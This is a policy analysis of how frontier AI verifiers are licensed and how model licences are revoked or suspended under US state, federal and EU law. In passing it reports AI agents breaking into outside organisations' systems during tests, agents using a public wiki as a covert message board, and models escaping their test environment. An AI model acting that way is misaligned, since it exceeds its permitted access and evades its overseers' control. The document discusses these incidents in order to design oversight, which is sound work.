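To get a licence, an organisation would submit a plan that sets out its tests, its staff's qualifications, any subcontractors, and how it will keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary would have to find the whole plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. Under section 3(c), the regulations must require revocation if the Under Secretary finds any of the following:

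- The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO has departed from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work.
- A material change has compromised its independence from the industry.
- Models it verified do not keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The IVO has a defence if it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections, and the developer's failure to make them was the cause.
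- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
- It has failed to meet its obligations under section 5.

Obsolescence is an unusual ground for revocation because a verifier could lose its licence without having done anything wrong. It suits a field in which a good test can become useless within two years. But someone has to notice that a verifier's methods are out of date, and the bill sets no term for an IVO's licence, so officials have no fixed date by which they must review them. The version of California's SB 813 introduced in February 2025 would have designated private oversight bodies for renewable three-year terms, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB813* (2025). The regulations under the FRONTIER Act could also set a term, preferably a shorter one.

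The legal defence for verified models gives an independent verification organisation (IVO) a reason to protect itself by listing every weakness it can think of, in case one of them later causes harm. Officials would then have to find the serious warnings in a very long report. Requiring IVOs to rank their findings by severity would make those warnings easier to find.

The licence matters more because the bill mostly shields IVOs from lawsuits. If a catastrophic risk materialised in a model that a licensed IVO had assessed, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Few organisations would do this work without some protection, since one claim could bankrupt them, but this much protection leaves a careless IVO with little to fear except revocation. The Under Secretary may hesitate to revoke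 a licence if only two or three IVOs exist and the IVO's clients could not find another.

### Illinois requires an audit, California so far does not

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois S.B. 315 on 7 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must hire an outside auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have demonstrated competence, including access to experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026),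 only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois does not license the people who carry out this compliance audit. The auditor sees unredacted material, though the company may forbid copying or insist that the auditor read it on company premises. Officials have a right only to the version the company has redacted. A company could therefore remove a finding it regarded as a trade secret, and the attorney general might never learn what the finding was.

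California addressed the quality of independent verification organizations (IVOs) before requiring anyone to use them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The procedures must take into account matters such as conflicts of interest, misrepresentation, poor record-keeping and lapses in cybersecurity. SB 813 does not list obsolete methods among these matters, but it does require the agency to review its criteria regularly.

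Developers do not have to hire one of these IVOs. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the act would be relevant evidence but would not settle the case, so developers have some incentive to volunteer. A California State Assembly analysis describes an earlier, more ambitious version in which a state commission would have written both a minimum standard and an advanced safety standard, but the enacted law does not include the commission.

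AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct an audit of an AI system's compliance with Californian law after 1 January 2029 without registering. Registered auditors may not audit their own work, or assign someone to a client if that person held a responsible job there in the area under audit during the past 12 months. The agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules, after giving notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final law bars this only during the audit. An auditor who hopes for a job at the company can therefore write a favourable report and apply as soon as the audit ends.

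The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version of AB 1405. According to Citizen Portal, the Chamber's witness called the bill premature because the field lacks objective standards for judging an auditor's quality. That description is fair, but the lack of standards is a better reason to write them than to let anyone sell audits without them.

Newsom ordered agencies to speed up both laws and convened four outside experts to advise on stronger ones. Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the report proposes that the state set mandatory standards and that licensed IVOs turn them into test procedures, assess developers continuously and send regulators their unredacted findings. The report also proposes a power to shut down models in an emergency. Random Lengths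 News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that testing would cover training, development and deployment. The proposals will not be binding until the legislature passes them.

| Law or proposal | What the outsider judges | How often | Who chooses the outsider | Official approval of the outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Yearly | Developer | None |
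| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Adequacy of the framework and safeguards | At least every six months | Developer | Licence |
| Illinois S.B. 315 | Compliance with the act's framework and disclosure rules | Yearly from 2028 | Developer | None |
| California SB 813 | Risks of an AI system or model | No duty to have an assessment | Developer | Designation |
| California AB 1405 | Compliance with Californian law | Whenever an audit takes place | Client | Registration from 2029 |
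| California's November 2026 report | Compliance with state safety standards | Continuously | Possibly the state | Licence |

### Delegated certification and the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known example of the danger of delegating safety checks. The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees certify, on its behalf, that parts of an aircraft meet its rules, because it has too few engineers to check everything. Boeing employees did much of this work on the 737 MAX. The aircraft had new flight-control software, MCAS, that could push its nose down based on a single sensor's reading. During development, Boeing gave MCAS much more power to move the tail surface that controls the nose, and key FAA specialists did not fully review the stronger version. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people.

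In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work on it was adequate. In its 2020 investigation, the House transportation committee cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents who did certification work said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

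American air travel became much safer over the decades in which the FAA relied on delegation, so the accidents don't show that delegation always fails. Congress kept the system in its 2020 reform but gave the FAA more control over which company employees could act for it. An IVO would also be more independent than Boeing's representatives, because it would be a separate organisation that reported directly to the government.

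The FAA's ignorance of MCAS is the more worrying precedent for AI. Section 5 would let the Under Secretary read an IVO's unredacted report and supporting materials, but only the IVO would get access to the developer's systems. If the Under Secretary wanted to reproduce a finding, it provides for another assessment by an IVO. Staff who only read reports would not know what to ask, so they could miss an important change to a model, just as the FAA missed the importance of the change to MCAS.

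### Who pays and who chooses

Most of these laws forbid paying auditors based on the result of the audit. That stops the crudest form of bribery, but auditors still want to be hired again the next year. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of METR telling a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories.

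The pressure will be strong in a market with so few customers. An IVO with three equally large clients would lose a third of its income if one of them left. The FRONTIER Act requires independence from the AI industry as a whole, which is hard for an organisation to show when all its income comes from AI companies. The Act leaves the detailed conflict rules to regulation, and section 5 does not repeat the ban on result-based payment that applies to the yearly audits.

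To remove the pressure, the taxpayer could fund every assessment, or the developer could pay a fee to the authority, which would then pick the verifier. California's November report suggests that the state consider assigning evaluations in this second way. Experimental evidence for the idea comes from a very different field, pollution auditing. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of a reform in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Auditors then reported more truthfully, and factories polluted less.

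The reform combined several changes, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment achieved by itself. Chimney emissions are also much easier to recheck than a claim that a model would not help a novice make a pathogen. Even so, the result supports taking the choice of verifier away from the developer. A new verifier would need time to learn how each company works, so the authority could appoint verifiers for two or three years and then rotate them.

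The November report also proposes a surcharge on the fees that companies pay auditors, with the proceeds going to CalCompute, a public computing service. This idea is less convincing because it would make a thorough audit more expensive than a quick one and would give none of the money to the people checking safety. A flat fee for each licensed developer, spent on the authority's own testers, would avoid both problems.

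### Finding enough qualified people

The workload is modest at first. If five companies counted as very large developers, and each six-monthly assessment took ten specialists three months, the country would need the equivalent of 25 full-time assessors (5 × 2 × 10 × 0.25). These numbers are assumptions, but even 75 assessors would fit in one office building. Recruiting them would be hard, because most of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that need assessing. Relying on a single firm of 25 would also leave officials without an alternative if they revoked its licence.

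Legislators have allowed some time for a market to develop. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay until 2028 gives auditors about a year and a half to build expertise. The FRONTIER Act would instead require very large developers to have an IVO starting one year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with the capacity to take on a client. If no applicant qualified, the duty would never begin. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs, so a shortage would at least be visible.

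Even light oversight of the checkers costs money. When AB 1405 was still a bill to enrol auditors and collect complaints about them, the agency that would run the programme estimated that it would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). Judging whether a verifier's methods are obsolete takes much rarer skills than keeping a list of auditors.

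An authority with a small team could still repeat some of the verifiers' tests itself. If it picked one test in five at random, and a repeat always exposed a false result, a verifier that had misreported one result would have a 20% chance of being caught. With five false results the chance would be 67% (1 − 0.8⁵), and with ten it would be 89%. Random checks would therefore probably catch a verifier that misreports many results, but they could easily miss a single serious error. Officials should always repeat the few tests that matter most to the safety case and check the rest at random.

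## Revocation for breach, false statements or failed renewal

Suppose the authority renews the company's licence on 1 March. In June an official tester repeats one of the biology tests and gets a much worse result than the one in the December file. The licence still has nine months to run, so officials must decide whether to revoke it, and the company will want to know what the officials have to prove.

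Proposals for AI licences contain little on revocation. An exception is ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, under which a regulator could revoke a developer's licences, delete its systems and prosecute it for breaking certain prohibitions. One prohibition is on systems that can escape their designated environment. A careful developer could therefore face criminal penalties for something it did not foresee. A law would do better to separate misconduct by the developer from danger in the model, because they need different proof and different remedies.

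### When the developer is at fault

The simplest ground for revocation is breach of a licence condition. Smith suggests conditions on the security of the weights, regular evaluations and monitoring after release. Suppose the licence allows only vetted laboratories to use the model for advanced biology, and officials find from access logs that the company sold the feature to 40 customers it had never checked. They have to prove what the condition required and that the company did not comply, but not that anybody was harmed. The usual standard in formal American agency hearings is a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the breach is more likely than not. Officials could easily meet that standard if the condition were "two people must approve every copy of the weights", but would struggle if it required only "adequate security".

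False information needs more care, since any long evidence file will contain honest mistakes. Suppose the company reported 300 test runs with no failures but left out another 12 in which the chatbot gave dangerous help. The true failure rate was 3.8%, but the file implied a rate below 1%. Officials should have to show that the omission was material, meaning that it could have changed their decision, and that somebody at the company knew about the missing runs or didn't care whether the file was accurate. A correction is normally enough for an honest mistake, unless the corrected figure shows that the model is unsafe. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) lists a ban on material misrepresentations in reports among the bill's rules on independent verification.

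Proving that a company failed to report an incident requires showing that the event met the legal definition, that the company knew about it and that the deadline passed. The dispute is likely to be over what the company knew. On 5 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The European Commission then said that it had received an incident report, but its spokesman would not say when. The date matters because the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a press report that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks.

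A company may also be unaware of an incident. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in November that AI companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). If the law penalised companies only over incidents they knew about, they would have a reason not to look for them. The duty should therefore extend to incidents that a company would have found with the monitoring its licence required.

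Revoking a licence over one late report would be excessive. Under the June discussion draft of the federal bill, a developer that failed to report a hazard found by an IVO would instead face a civil penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Deliberate concealment is a stronger ground for revocation, because the authority relies on the company for most of what it knows about the model.

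### When the developer is not at fault

At renewal, officials may find that the evidence no longer meets the standard. For example, the safety case may have assumed that attackers would get past the filters once in 1,000 attempts, while the new file shows that they now succeed once in 50. The developer bears the burden of proof at this stage, so officials only need to find that it has not shown the model to be acceptably safe. The licence then lapses rather than being revoked, but the company loses its permission either way. Under the American explosives rule *§ 555.71 Opportunity for compliance*, ATF must normally give its reasons and a chance to comply before it either revokes a licence or refuses to renew one.

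During a licence term, a university might also publish an attack that defeats the model's safeguards, even though the company has kept every condition and reported everything. To revoke the licence, the authority should have to show that the safety case has failed and that the company cannot repair it within a reasonable time. One unconfirmed paper is weak evidence for this, but a result that the authority's own testers have reproduced is much stronger. The law has to include this ground expressly, or the company will argue that it has complied with its licence and is entitled to keep it.

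The FDA already has such a power over drugs that it approves early, on preliminary evidence, through a route called accelerated approval. According to Witten (2023), *Presiding Officer’s Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing*, the FDA may withdraw the approval if a required follow-up study fails to verify the drug's benefit, or if other evidence demonstrates that the drug "is not shown to be safe or effective". Officials do not have to prove that the drug is dangerous or that the manufacturer did anything wrong.

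An AI authority could copy the first of these grounds. It might license the chatbot based on a test in which novices planned laboratory work on paper. The licence would require the company to complete, within six months, a trial in which novices do supervised laboratory work with harmless organisms. If the trial found that the chatbot made novices much more capable, that result alone would be a ground for revocation. Both sides would know this in advance, which partly answers thezvi's worry about unpredictable losses.

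### From the notice to the appeal

American agencies already have a general procedure for taking away a licence. Under section 558(c), in GovInfo's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, an agency must give the holder written notice of the facts or conduct at issue and an "opportunity to demonstrate or achieve compliance with all lawful requirements" before it opens proceedings to withdraw, suspend or revoke the licence.

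In the biology example, the authority would write to the company in June with the evidence from the access logs. The company could reply that officials had misread the logs, or it could cut off the 40 customers and start checking new ones. Correcting the breach would usually end the case. The explosives rules give the holder 15 days to respond. That is enough time to close some accounts but not to retrain a model, so an AI law would need different periods for different faults.

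The statute lets an agency skip the warning and the second chance if the holder acted wilfully, or where "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". Courts have generally treated conduct as wilful if the holder broke the rule deliberately or with careless disregard for it. A sales manager who knew about the biology condition and ignored it would probably meet that test, as would an executive who removed failed runs from the evidence file. In the executive's case, later compliance could not change the fact that the licence was obtained dishonestly.

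The exception for public safety is harder to confine. An authority could claim that almost any fault in a frontier model affects public safety, and then no developer would ever get a warning. The explosives rules offer a partial safeguard, because the official has to allege the exception in the notice, where the holder can contest it. Even when an exception applies, section 558(c) removes only the advance warning, and the company can still claim whatever hearing the law provides. (Emergency orders, which take effect at once, need rules of their own.)

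An officer who has not worked on the case should run the hearing. When a statute requires a formal hearing on the record, section 557 of the same title lets both sides propose findings and requires the decision to give findings and reasons on every material issue. It also forbids interested outsiders to discuss the merits privately with the people making the decision. This ban would be useful for AI, where company staff and officials may talk every week about tests and incidents. A licensing statute would have to explicitly require a formal hearing, since many agency decisions follow a less formal procedure. It should also let the officer close part of the hearing when the evidence would explain how to make a weapon.

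A company that loses its license could appeal within the agency and then go to court. Judges would mostly ask whether the evidence supported the decision and whether the agency had explained it, and would not test the model again. The agency's written reasons would therefore matter to both sides.

### Steps short of revocation

Most breaches don't justify ending a licence, so the authority needs milder sanctions.

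| Step | What the authority does | A case that would suit it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Records the breach and sets a date for correcting it | The company reports a minor incident two days late |
| Fine | Makes the company pay for past misconduct | The company sold the biology feature without checking customers |
| Added condition | Requires a new safeguard or test | Outsiders find a way past one filter |
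| Restriction | Limits the model to certain users or features | The safeguards stop novices but not skilled attackers |
| Suspension | Withdraws permission until the company meets stated conditions | The company cannot establish who has copied the weights |
| Revocation | Ends the licence | The company hid failed tests, or no safeguard makes the risk acceptable |

Officials should be able to start at any level of sanction. A company that hides evidence of a serious danger should not get a warning first just because it has no earlier offences.

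A fine is a poor response when the developer is not at fault, and paying one does not make a model safer. Added conditions and restrictions suit those cases better. Restriction is especially useful when a model is valuable to vetted users but dangerous if available to the public, because users such as hospitals can keep access while anonymous users lose it. Suspension should always come with written conditions for lifting it. Otherwise, officials could suspend a licence indefinitely without ever having to justify revoking it.

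The size of a fine also matters. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The FRONTIER Act caps fines for several breaches at $1 million a day, which over a full year would come to 0.7% of that company's revenue. The EU's AI Act caps fines for general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which would be $1.5 billion for the same company.

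### The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The EU does not license frontier models, but it can take one off its market. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The mildest power, under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 91*, is to request documents and information from a developer. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 92* lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model through an API or to its source code.

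The strongest powers are in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request a developer to:

- comply with its duties under Articles 53 and 54, which include documentation and copyright
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk across the EU
- restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

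The Commission can fine a developer that does not comply with a request, gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model.

The article sets no specific test for a recall, the harshest measure, yet it requires a prior evaluation before the Commission can request that a developer reduce risk. The Commission would still have to respect proportionality, a general principle of EU law, so it could hardly recall a model over a missing document. The clause on compliance also leaves out Article 55, which contains the additional duties for the most advanced models, including incident reporting. The Commission therefore could not use that clause to order a developer to report a hidden incident, though it could fine the developer for hiding it.

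The Commission's AI Office may open a structured dialogue before requesting a measure. If the developer of one of the most advanced models offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. As in a settlement, the developer avoids a finding against it, and officials get an enforceable promise without a long dispute.

So far the Commission has mostly asked for information. It sent its first formal requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered safety, outside evaluations and monitoring. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

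On 11 September, when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and on 6 November it sent both companies more questions. According to ECO, Virkkunen wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. She said the Commission had learned of some of them from the press.

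*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which several research and advocacy groups urge the EU to follow these questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The Commission had apparently announced no breach and no measure under Article 93 by the end of November, but four months is too short to conclude that it never will.

It may also lack the power to act on these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the act covers a model that escapes during testing. The act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, experts doubt that the act applies, while a Commission official argued that it can if the escape affects the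 EU market. A licence that covered training and internal use would avoid this dispute.

### How long a contested withdrawal can take

The FDA approved Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, through its accelerated route in February 2011. An early trial had found fewer premature births but had not shown that the babies were healthier, so the FDA required a second trial. That trial had nearly four times as many patients and found no significant effect on premature births or on the babies' health.

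On 5 October 2020 the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing the approval. Nine days later the drug's owner requested a hearing, a request that Covis inherited when it took over the drug. The FDA granted it in August 2021. The two sides then spent more than a year preparing and arguing over documents, and the hearing took place in October 2022. The outside experts voted 15–0 that the second trial had not verified the drug's benefit. Covis agreed, but argued that the trial did not cancel the earlier result because it had enrolled women at lower risk, mostly outside the United States. An AI developer could easily make the same kind of argument about an unwelcome test.

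A panel voted 14–1 to take the drug Makena off the market, according to WNYC's *FDA pulls the only approved drug for preventing premature birth*. In March 2023 its manufacturer, Covis, offered to withdraw it voluntarily over several months, but the FDA refused. The FDA made its final decision in April, two and a half years after withdrawal was proposed (Craven, 2023, *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*). It said the drug was no longer shown to be effective and that its benefits did not outweigh its risks. *Final Decision on Withdrawal of MAKENA (Hydroxyprogesterone Caproate)* (FDA, 2023) also covered eight applications for generic versions.

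Makena went through what the law calls an expedited procedure. The manufacturer had 15 days to request a hearing and another 30 to submit its data, though it obtained an extension. Most of the delay came afterwards, while the FDA decided whether to hold a hearing and then prepared for it. The case may have been unusually slow. The FDA took about 11 months from proposal to decision in an earlier dispute over using Avastin to treat breast cancer. Congress also changed the procedure for later accelerated-approval cases in December 2022.

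Even an 11-month revocation procedure would be too slow for an AI licence that lasts one year. If faults come to light at random times, the licence will have six months left on average, so officials would usually do better to wait and refuse renewal. Revocation is useful only if the whole procedure takes perhaps two or three months. The law could give the authority 30 days to start a hearing and another 30 to decide after it ends. These deadlines would have to bind officials as well as the company.

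### Why authorities seldom revoke, and whether the threat still works

Regulators rarely take away a large company's licence against its will, partly because doing so takes so much work. The docket on withdrawing approval of the drug Makena grew to more than 250 documents, according to JD Supra, and an AI company could far outspend a small authority on lawyers and experts. Customers who depend on the product will also object, and officials have to admit that something they approved is no longer acceptable. Many cases end before revocation because the holder corrects the fault or gives up the licence.

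Political pressure can add to regulators' reluctance. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes intense pressure from the US administration on European regulators to enforce their law on online platforms less strictly. An order to recall an American company's AI model could well bring the same pressure, although it would fall under a different law.

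The threat of revocation may not deter companies that doubt officials will carry it out. Suppose that skipping a safeguard would save a company $50 million and that losing its licence would cost it $10 billion. If the company puts the chance of revocation at one in 1,000, its expected loss is only $10 million, so skipping the safeguard pays. If it puts the chance of a $300 million fine at 50%, its expected loss is $150 million, so the fine deters it far more than revocation does, despite being much smaller.

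This calculation assumes that the company cares only about average losses, but executives and investors may give more weight to a small chance of ruin. Revocation can also make lesser sanctions work better. The regulation scholars Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in 1992 that an authority whose only penalty is drastic will find it politically very hard to use, but that an authority with a full range of penalties can escalate when a company refuses to cooperate. A developer is more likely to accept a restriction on its biology feature if it knows that refusing could lead to suspension and then revocation.

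The argument therefore supports having milder sanctions, but it is a poor reason to abolish revocation, especially if officials can revoke permission for one model without closing the company.

### The free-speech objection

In the United States, a developer could also argue that the licence itself violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech, as Will Duffield did about the Center for AI Policy's bill. On this view, requiring a licence to publish a model is a prior restraint, much like requiring a licence to print a newspaper. Courts are especially hostile to such restraints.

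Some courts have treated source code as protected speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held in *Bernstein* that export licences for encryption source code were a prior restraint. The ruling never became settled law, because the full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and the government then relaxed its rules. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

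Supporters of licensing can reply that a model's weights differ from source code, because programmers can read source code but nobody can read billions of numbers and find an idea in them. In *Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the order was aimed at what the program did. A licence aimed at a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks could rely on the same reasoning. That reasoning is a weaker defence of a rule about biology, where the danger is the information the model gives people.

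A company that runs a chatbot keeps the weights and gives users only the answers, which raises the separate question of whether those answers are speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. That ruling does not bind other courts, and users might still claim a right to receive the answers.

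Even if a court treated a model as speech, the government could argue that the danger justifies the restraint, which would be difficult but not hopeless. The Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, but in 1979 a district judge temporarily blocked a magazine article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the second case after a newspaper published similar material. An authority that revoked a licence after the model's weights had spread would face the same problem, because the material would already be public.

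The ground for revocation may matter as much as the nature of the model. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let judges shut down a newspaper because of what it had already printed. Revoking a licence because a chatbot had expressed offensive opinions would be similar. But in *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the court let officials close a bookshop where prostitution was taking place, because the closure had nothing to do with the books. Revocation for lying to officials, hiding an incident or failing to guard the weights is closer to the bookshop case. A licensing law is therefore more likely to be upheld if its conditions concern security, honesty and dangerous capabilities, and it gives officials no say over a model's opinions.

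In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a quick decision, prompt review by a court and proof from the censor that the film was unprotected. A process as slow as Makena's would fail that standard if it kept protected speech off the market in the meantime. If the rule on proof also applied to renewing AI licences, the authority might have to prove each year that a model was too dangerous, and a fixed-term licence would lose much of its advantage over one that lasts until officials revoke it.

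## Emergency suspension when danger is imminent

Even a two-month revocation procedure is too slow for some dangers. Suppose the licensed company discovers on a Saturday that one of its AI agents has broken into several outside businesses and is still moving through their networks. Officials need to be able to stop the model that day, using whatever evidence they have, and hold the hearing afterwards.

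An emergency suspension rests on weaker evidence than revocation, so it has to be short. If it could last indefinitely, officials could shut down a model on suspicion and never have to prove that the company had breached its licence or that its safety case had failed. A suspension doesn't imply that the company did anything wrong. The licence still exists, and the authority can start revocation proceedings while the model is off.

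Federal agencies have a similar pair of powers over contractors. They can suspend a contractor immediately on "adequate evidence" of misconduct, which the procurement rules define as enough to support a reasonable belief, but they normally need a preponderance of the evidence to exclude one for years. The Supreme Court has allowed agencies in other fields to act before holding a hearing. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it let inspectors close a dangerous mine because the owner could get a prompt hearing afterwards.

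### What the Secretary of Commerce would have to find

Section 8 of the House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model after finding that its development, deployment or internal use presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill does not license models, so this power would apply to models that never needed permission.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage to property. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct:

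- The model gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

An imminent catastrophic risk is defined as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". The risk must be present or close, but the harm itself could be years away. A model that could help someone build a weapon over the next three years arguably presents a risk today. A company would object that this reading gives "imminent" almost no meaning, and a court might agree. Congress could settle the question by requiring that serious harm be likely to occur before an ordinary procedure could finish.

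The Secretary would have to put the finding in writing, with the facts and the main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the written finding must include a technical assessment that applies them. But Section 8 does not require the Secretary to publish any methods, so a Secretary who published none could skip the assessment. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement.

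### From a provisional order to a final one

The full finding takes time, so the Secretary could first issue a provisional order, without a technical assessment, on a "preliminary determination" that the danger exists. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard. If the danger were too close for that, the Secretary could act without notice, but would have to explain why in writing when serving the order and then promptly give the company a chance to fix the problem.

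The table shows the latest dates for an order that the Secretary serves on 1 June, if the company waits until the last day to ask for a hearing.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 June | The provisional order takes effect when the company receives it |
| 4 June | Deadline for sending Congress a copy |
| 11 June | Deadline for the company to request an expedited hearing |
| 11 July | Deadline for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide |
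| 16 July | The provisional order lapses if no final order has replaced it |
| 13 October | A final order issued on 15 July lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

A company that asked for a hearing on the first day would get a decision by 1 July. The provisional order would lapse seven days after the decision, on 8 July at the latest, unless the Secretary had issued a final order. Asking early can therefore shorten the shutdown by about a week, and by much more if the Secretary decides quickly.

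These deadlines bind the government. The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in force. If the company has asked for a hearing, the Secretary must decide its case first. If the Secretary misses the deadline, the model can go back into service. The Secretary also can't issue a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts have materially changed.

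At the hearing, the Secretary must show the company all the information behind the order and demonstrate that "adequate evidence" supports it. Section 8 does not define that phrase. If it means what it means in federal contracting, the standard is lower than for revocation. A lower standard makes sense for an order that lasts 45 days, but less so for a final order, which lasts up to 90 days and which the Secretary can renew any number of times, for up to 90 days each. Each renewal needs a new written finding based on current facts, but section 8 does not provide for a new hearing. After a year, the suspension would be hard to distinguish from revocation, except that officials would have met a lower standard of proof.

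### What an order covers

An order could leave the model running and only bar the company from offering one feature, serving certain customers, or operating without a named safeguard. In the June example, the Secretary could let ordinary customers keep the chatbot while barring the agents from any network outside the company. The order would have to describe the dangerous activity in reasonable detail, set a timetable for compliance and give the conditions for lifting it. It would also have to describe any correction the company could make to remove the danger.

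Without a rule on modified models, a company could retrain a suspended model slightly and release it under a new name. By default, a suspension order would therefore also apply to any version made by changing the model's weights, for example by fine-tuning it, compressing it or merging it with another model. The order would also apply to new models that the company trains "in substantial part" on the suspended model's outputs, weights or internal representations.

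The rule on new models covers only those developed after the company receives the order. If the company had trained a small model on the large one's answers in May, the June order would not automatically cover it, although the Secretary could name it separately. From June onwards, the rule could be very broad, because developers often train new models on text generated by older ones. A suspension might therefore delay a company's whole next generation of models. The bill does not specify how much training data counts as a substantial part.

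The order binds the developer, its affiliates and their successors, along with anyone who knows about it and acts in concert with them. It doesn't seem to bind a stranger who downloaded the weights in April and runs them independently.

### Lifting the order and going to court

The Secretary must lift the order, or part of it, once its stated conditions are met or the activity would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. The company can apply for this at any time, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. The Secretary can summarily reject a second application that rests on the same facts as the first. Final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order go on the public record, with redactions, but the bill does not require the Secretary to publish provisional orders.

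A court could not normally review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. The company in the example might therefore wait about six weeks before a judge could hear its case, and by then the order might have lapsed. The bill exempts claims that section 8, or the Secretary's authority under the act, violates the Constitution. On a narrow reading of that exemption, a company could challenge the law itself but not argue that a particular order violated its rights.

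Once there is a final order, the company can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within 10 days. The order stays in force unless the court decides otherwise. The judge can set it aside if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, which gives the Secretary wide latitude on technical questions. Appeals go to the D.C. Circuit.

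A company that ignored an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day for each violation. That is about 7% of daily revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year, so it might be willing to pay for a week or two. The criminal penalties are a stronger deterrent, because anyone who wilfully breaks an order, or directs somebody else to, could go to prison for up to 10 years.

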